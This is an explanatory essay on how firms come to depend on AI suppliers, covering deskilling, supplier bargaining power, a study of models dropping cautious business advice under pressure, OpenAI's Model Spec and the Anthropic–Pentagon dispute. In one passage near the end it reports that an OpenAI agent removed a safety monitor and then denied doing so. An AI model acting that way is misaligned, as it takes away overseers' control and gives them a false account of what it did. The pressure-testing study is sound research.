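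Lower employment among young people doesn't necessarily mean lost expertise, because some may be learning elsewhere and some of the missing jobs may have taught them little. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships, residencies and simulators to spread if firms stop hiring beginners. Catalini and colleagues, who call the problem the Missing Junior Loop, think practice with AI simulations could also speed up learning. Somebody would still have to pay for this training, and a firm that trains juniors may lose them to a rival that doesn't.

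Experienced people can lose skills too. The Decoder reports a 2025 Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. Their detection rate for precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI was the cause, the hospital now depends more on its supplier than it did when it bought the tool.

A whole profession could lose knowledge if good AI advice discourages learning, as in a theory by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar. According to *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, 2026), a good decision needs both general knowledge and facts about the particular case. People usually acquire both together, so when AI supplies the facts about the case, they also add less to the general knowledge that others share.

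Suppose a profession's stock of knowledge is 100 units, a tenth of it goes out of date each year, and its members add 10 units a year. If AI cuts their additions to 5 units a year, the stock gradually falls to 50 and stays there. But the less people know in general, the less they gain from learning about particular cases. If additions therefore keep falling as the stock shrinks, the stock may fall towards zero. Mandatory training can prevent this by ensuring that members keep adding knowledge, and so can AI that adds enough new knowledge.

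The proposed remedy is a temporary moratorium on AI agents, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Few patients would welcome this, because it would mean accepting mistakes today that a better model would have avoided. Professional training requirements seem a more realistic way to keep people learning.

A shortage of successors benefits existing experts. Executives who save money by hiring fewer juniors this year may have to bargain with a few irreplaceable seniors in 2040. Those seniors would have the advantage Crozier described, unless models had learned the rest of their work by then.

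### The pressure to remove the last bottleneck

For a short time, teams of a person and a computer could beat either alone at chess and Go. Then the computers improved, and human help no longer made them stronger. Autor and Thompson ask which other partnerships between people and computers will be as brief. Work on rare diseases may already be an example. In the *RareLens* test, physicians working with the system succeeded at every stage in 10% of rare cases, less than half the rate of the system alone.

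Crozier also saw that experts' privileges provoke a reaction: colleagues resent depending on them, and the organization responds with more rules and more central control. When those experts are expensive, executives also have a financial reason to tighten control. High salaries attract automation too, because a developer who automates part of a radiologist's work can sell the result to thousands of hospitals. By contrast, no developer will build a model just to replace the one mechanic who understands an old cigarette machine in a single factory. His knowledge may be safe until a general-purpose model can learn it from a few weeks of video at almost no cost.

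## How much control does the model's supplier have over its customers' decisions?

If a general-purpose model learned how to fix the old cigarette machine from video, the factory would depend on the model instead of its mechanic. Few factories could train such a model themselves, so most would rent one from an outside supplier. Resource dependence theory predicts that the supplier would then gain some of the mechanic's bargaining power.

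An example with invented figures shows how much the supplier could take. Keeping a factory's machine running is worth 100 a day. A mechanic does it for 40, which leaves the factory 60. A supplier then offers a model that lets the machine's operators do the repairs themselves, which would save the factory 40 a day before the supplier's fee. If the factory and the supplier split that saving equally, the supplier charges 20 and the factory keeps 80.

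Ten years later the mechanic has retired and nobody has learned his skills. Without the model, the factory would have to call in a repair firm, which would leave it with only 20 a day. Renewing the contract is now worth 80, so the supplier can charge 40, the same amount the mechanic used to earn. The executives could have prevented this by keeping one mechanic in practice, but they would have had to keep paying for the skills they bought the model to replace.

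### Price, access and updates

A supplier that can suspend a customer's account can influence the customer's decisions, which a high fee alone doesn't do. A firm that can't operate without the model has a reason to avoid displeasing the supplier. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) uses the term "private governance" for cases where a company's contracts and technical choices settle socially important matters that the people affected can hardly negotiate. Marciniak sees the greatest risk where people need the service, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to get a decision reviewed. He is writing about human rights, but executives could use the same four conditions to assess their own suppliers.

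Model updates can change a customer's decisions without anyone intending it. In an earlier example, the factory stopped any machine with more than a 12.5% chance of failing that week. Suppose the supplier releases a new version that estimates a 14% chance of failure for machines with a particular vibration pattern, where the old version estimated 11%. The factory starts stopping machines it used to leave running, although nobody there has changed the rule. The new version may well be more accurate. The model staff can check by running both versions on old records, but only while the old version is available. If the supplier withdraws it, the factory has to accept the change or find another model, on a timetable it didn't choose.

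### Recommendations that resist pressure

After a language model has learned from text, its supplier usually gives it alignment training, which teaches it to follow instructions and favour values such as safety and honesty. *Behavioural feasible set*, by Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements, tests how this training affects a model's business advice. The title refers to the range of recommendations a customer can get from a model by rewording the instructions.

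Park wrote 20 business scenarios with two options each. One, called the cautious option here, matched the values that suppliers say they train their models to have. The other served a business aim such as profit or speed. In one scenario, tests at a food company show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the levels, or halt production until it finds the source. Each model answered every scenario 50 times without added pressure, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: a reminder of the duty to shareholders, a threat from competitors, and a crisis likely to bankrupt the company within months.

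Two of the models were small commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The other two were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that anyone can download. Only one of these versions had gone through alignment training. They were otherwise the same, so that training must account for the differences between them.

Park counted a reversal when a model favoured the cautious option without pressure but chose it less than half the time under pressure.

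| Model | Cautious answers without pressure | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment training | 49% | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama after alignment training | 89% | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT | 100% | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude | 100% | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

The totals differ because a scenario counted only if the model initially favoured the cautious option. The original Llama did so in 10 of the 20.

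The commercial models never reversed on physical safety or honesty. But when a decision affected third parties, GPT reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%. An executive who chooses between two suppliers therefore also chooses which recommendations she can get, probably without knowing it.

### How far does a customer have to push?

Park models the supplier's influence as a limit on how far a customer's instructions can move a model away from its usual answers. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, expressed in units called nats. To reverse a recommendation, the customer must at least get the model to the point where it picks each option half the time. If the model normally picks the cautious option with probability p, the distance to that point is

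½ ln(½ / p) + ½ ln(½ / (1 − p))

This comes to about 0.51 nats when p is 90% and 1.61 nats when p is 99%. The two shifts are similar in percentage points (40 and 49), but the second distance is about three times as large because the other option has to become 50 times as likely, compared with five times in the first. If training allowed customers to move a model by 1 nat, they might reverse a recommendation it gives 90% of the time, but they could not reverse one it gives 99% of the time.

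Customers can't observe the limit. But if the theory is right, scenarios with a higher threshold should be harder to reverse, and they were in the aligned Llama. Pressure reversed two of the four scenarios with thresholds below 0.3 nats, two of the six between 0.3 and 1, and none of the nine above 1.

GPT fits the theory less well. Without pressure, both GPT and Claude chose the cautious option in every run, but under pressure GPT reversed its choice 15 times as often as Claude. A customer who sees a model give the same answer every day can't tell from that alone how firmly the supplier has fixed the answer.

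The original Llama's 67% also overstates its flexibility. In the scenarios that counted, its share of cautious answers fell from 58% to 43% on average. GPT's share fell further, from 100% to 74%, but crossed 50% less often. The original Llama's answers were close to a coin toss, which made them easy to sway but not much use as advice.

### Whose interests does the model put first?

In a second study, Park asked the two Llama versions to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. Each version produced 400 rankings. Llama put shareholders first in 69% of rankings before alignment training and 28% afterwards. The share that put customers first rose from 8% to 42%.

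Alignment training changed which groups the model favoured, but the rankings stayed about as unbalanced as before. Park converted them into weights and added up how far each group's weight was from an equal fifth. The total only fell from 0.316 to 0.300, so a firm that wanted a neutral adviser couldn't have got one from either version. A firm that used the aligned version to plan budget cuts would start from priorities its executives had never discussed.

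Meta may not have chosen those priorities. The same training also teaches a model to follow instructions and answer questions, which could shift its rankings even if nobody at Meta had a view on shareholders.

### Do the scenarios show limits on real decisions?

Park concludes that better prompting can't solve the problem. The experiments don't quite support this, because the prompts were simple by design and the pressure was brief. A real food company would give the model its safety policy, its test results and the relevant law, and the staff responsible for the model could tell it to apply a particular rule. The commercial models tested were also small, and their suppliers have since released newer ones.

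A more basic problem is that the pressure didn't make the risky option any better. Contaminated food is just as dangerous when the company is nearly bankrupt, so a good food-safety consultant might recommend halting production in all four versions of the scenario. An unchanged recommendation could therefore reflect either a constraint on the model or simply a sound answer. A fairer test would add facts that ought to change the recommendation, such as a second laboratory's discovery that the first had mixed up its samples.

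Customers can also reject the model's recommendations. The plant manager, for example, can continue production after reading a recommendation to halt it. The supplier has more influence where staff approve recommendations without reading them, as an overloaded regional director might, or where the model acts by itself.

Some of these limits help the customer. Headquarters may want a model that a desperate plant manager can't talk into ignoring contamination. The limits also protect people outside the firm, who bear the risk but don't write the prompt. An executive facing bankruptcy has the strongest reason to gamble with outsiders' safety, so a limit that gave way under that pressure would do little to protect them.

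Other limits could do harm. Park imagines an organization that is legally required to allocate scarce medical resources by clinical criteria, but whose model won't endorse this because it was trained to avoid discrimination. The organization would have to accept the limit, change supplier or make the decision without AI.

Executives might even welcome a supplier's limits. Park suggests that they may hand over contested decisions because a model that rules out some of the options ends the argument. They might be happy to pass on a dispute like the one over staff schedules at Weave, the fashion company. If they did this often, the firm could get worse at settling disputes itself and more dependent on the supplier. The supplier could gain influence this way without seeking it, though Park offers no evidence that this happens.

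### OpenAI's order of command

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, it revised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. In the revised version, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Developers include any business that builds a product or an internal tool on OpenAI's models.

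OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year earlier, gives the full order of authority:

1. **Root.** These rules come only from the Spec and its detailed policies, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Most are prohibitions.
2. **System.** OpenAI alone sets these rules too, but it can vary them, for example by product or by the user's age.
3. **Developer.** These are the business customer's instructions.
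4. **User.** These are the requests of the person using the product.
5. **Guideline.** These are defaults, such as tone, that the model can drop if the context suggests it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found this order fundamentally unchanged.

Suppose a bank builds an assistant on an OpenAI model and tells it to discuss only the bank's own accounts. That instruction takes priority if a customer asks about a rival's savings rate, but OpenAI's root rules take priority over any bank instruction that conflicts with them. OpenAI notes that developers may not know that its system messages exist or what they contain, so the bank may not be able to tell which of OpenAI's rules are in force.

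OpenAI says it keeps the fixed rules few. It explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that if models followed the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one of its examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write the plan without first asking the user to justify the business ethically. The October version of the Model Spec adds that a model can point out consequences a user may have overlooked, but shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would want on reflection as the user's decision.

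Some of the fixed rules serve interests other than the customer's. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A ban on helping to build weapons protects both the public and OpenAI, but a customer could also run into a rule that mainly protects OpenAI from embarrassment.

The values a supplier trains into its models will probably matter more as customers leave more decisions to them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the revision partly to models' need for good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. A firm that tells an agent to "sort out the overdue invoices" leaves it to decide how hard to press a struggling customer. Unless the firm writes a policy on this, the agent will rely on what it learned in training.

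OpenAI doesn't fully control its models either. In its own tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the Spec 87% of the time, up from 72% for the older GPT-4o. A week before the October revision, the company said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). When a model departs from the Spec, the customer doesn't necessarily gain control, since the model may be doing something that neither OpenAI nor the customer chose.

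### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also use contracts to restrict what customers do with a model. In the best-known dispute over such terms, Anthropic and the US defence department failed to agree on how the department could use Claude, Anthropic's model, after signing a $200 million contract in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). They disagreed about whether the supplier or the customer should decide which lawful uses were acceptable.

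In February 2026, the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. President Donald Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the company was endangering national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down. The company went to court in both California and Washington, D.C., because the defence department had relied on two legal designations.

*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California called the supply chain risk designation before her "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the department could still reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but it could not order other agencies to cut ties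 with the company or stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered necessary and authorized by the contract. Anthropic said it "respectfully disagrees" and pointed to the California ruling (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Unless that court overturns the September ruling, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work.

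Anthropic could refuse the department's terms, but it couldn't make the department accept its own. The appeals court's majority accepted that a customer can reasonably worry that a supplier might enforce its terms by changing the model itself, which the customer might not notice until the model failed to do something. Any firm that rents a model could have the same worry. Unlike the department, though, a firm can only negotiate or leave, because it can't declare its supplier a security risk or tell other companies to stop using it for certain work.

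A firm that leaves one supplier over a restriction may face a similar one at the next. OpenAI's Spec also prohibits using its models for mass surveillance, and the October revision left that rule unchanged, though a supplier may privately agree to different terms with a particular customer.

### Rival suppliers and the cost of leaving

In the factory example, the supplier could charge 40 a day because the only alternative was a repair firm that left the factory 20. If a rival offers an equally good model that would leave the factory 90, the gain from staying with the first supplier is only 10, and the fee drops to 5. But if switching costs the equivalent of 20 a day, the rival's offer is worth 70 to the factory, and the first supplier can charge 15. Competition therefore protects a customer well when switching costs are low.

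Marciniak says a customer may have adapted its data, workflows, security procedures and employees' skills to one provider. He doesn't measure how hard these would be to change, which will vary a great deal between customers. A firm that uses a model to summarize reports could probably switch in an afternoon. The defence department was still removing Claude seven months after the dispute began, though the lawsuits may explain part of the delay.

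Switching suppliers can become harder once a firm's experts have taught the supplier's model what they know. If a support team has spent three years correcting an assistant, and only the supplier can read the memory that holds those corrections, the firm loses them when it leaves. The same corrections that made the employees easier to replace also made the firm more dependent on the supplier. Executives can limit this dependence by keeping their own copies of instructions, corrections and test cases, and by periodically trying them on a second supplier's model.

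Marciniak also warns that competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or chipmaker. If a firm has two model suppliers, a single price rise or outage may then affect both.

### Downloading the model instead

A firm can avoid several of these risks by using an open-weight model, such as Amazon's Ergo, Mistral's Large 4 or Meta's Llama. Once the firm has its own copy, the developer can't change it or take it away, although a licence may restrict its use. A firm that runs the copy on rented computers still depends on the cloud provider, but it can move the copy elsewhere.

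A downloaded model keeps the values its developer trained into it. The aligned Llama in Park's experiments was an open-weight model, and it reversed its recommendations less often than the rented GPT did. Unlike a renter, however, the owner of a copy can train it further. Part of the supplier's influence would then go to the executives who decide what the model should learn and the staff who train it.

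Whether renting a model is cheaper than running one depends heavily on how much a firm uses it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a supplier charges 10 cents per case, while running an open-weight model costs €200,000 a year for staff and computers, plus 2 cents per case. Running its own model saves the firm 8 cents per case, so it is cheaper overall only above 2.5 million cases a year. If the open-weight model also makes one more mistake per 100 cases, and each mistake costs €20 to fix, the extra mistakes cost 20 cents per case. That is more than the 8 cents saved, so renting would be cheaper at any volume.

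The result of that comparison depends on the task. Open models, like those for abdominal scans and rare diseases described in the previous section, may already be good enough for some specialized work. A firm that needs the best available reasoning on unfamiliar problems may have to rent a model.

An open-weight model can lower the fee a firm pays its supplier even if the firm never installs it. Suppose the factory could run one that would leave it 80 a day after all costs. Its current supplier's model is worth 100, so the gain from renewing is 20 and the fee falls from 40 to 10. If the supplier then improves its model until it is worth 140 a day, and the best open-weight alternative still leaves the factory 80, the fee rises to 30. The factory now keeps 110 a day instead of 90, but it would lose 30 a day rather than 10 if the supplier withdrew the model.
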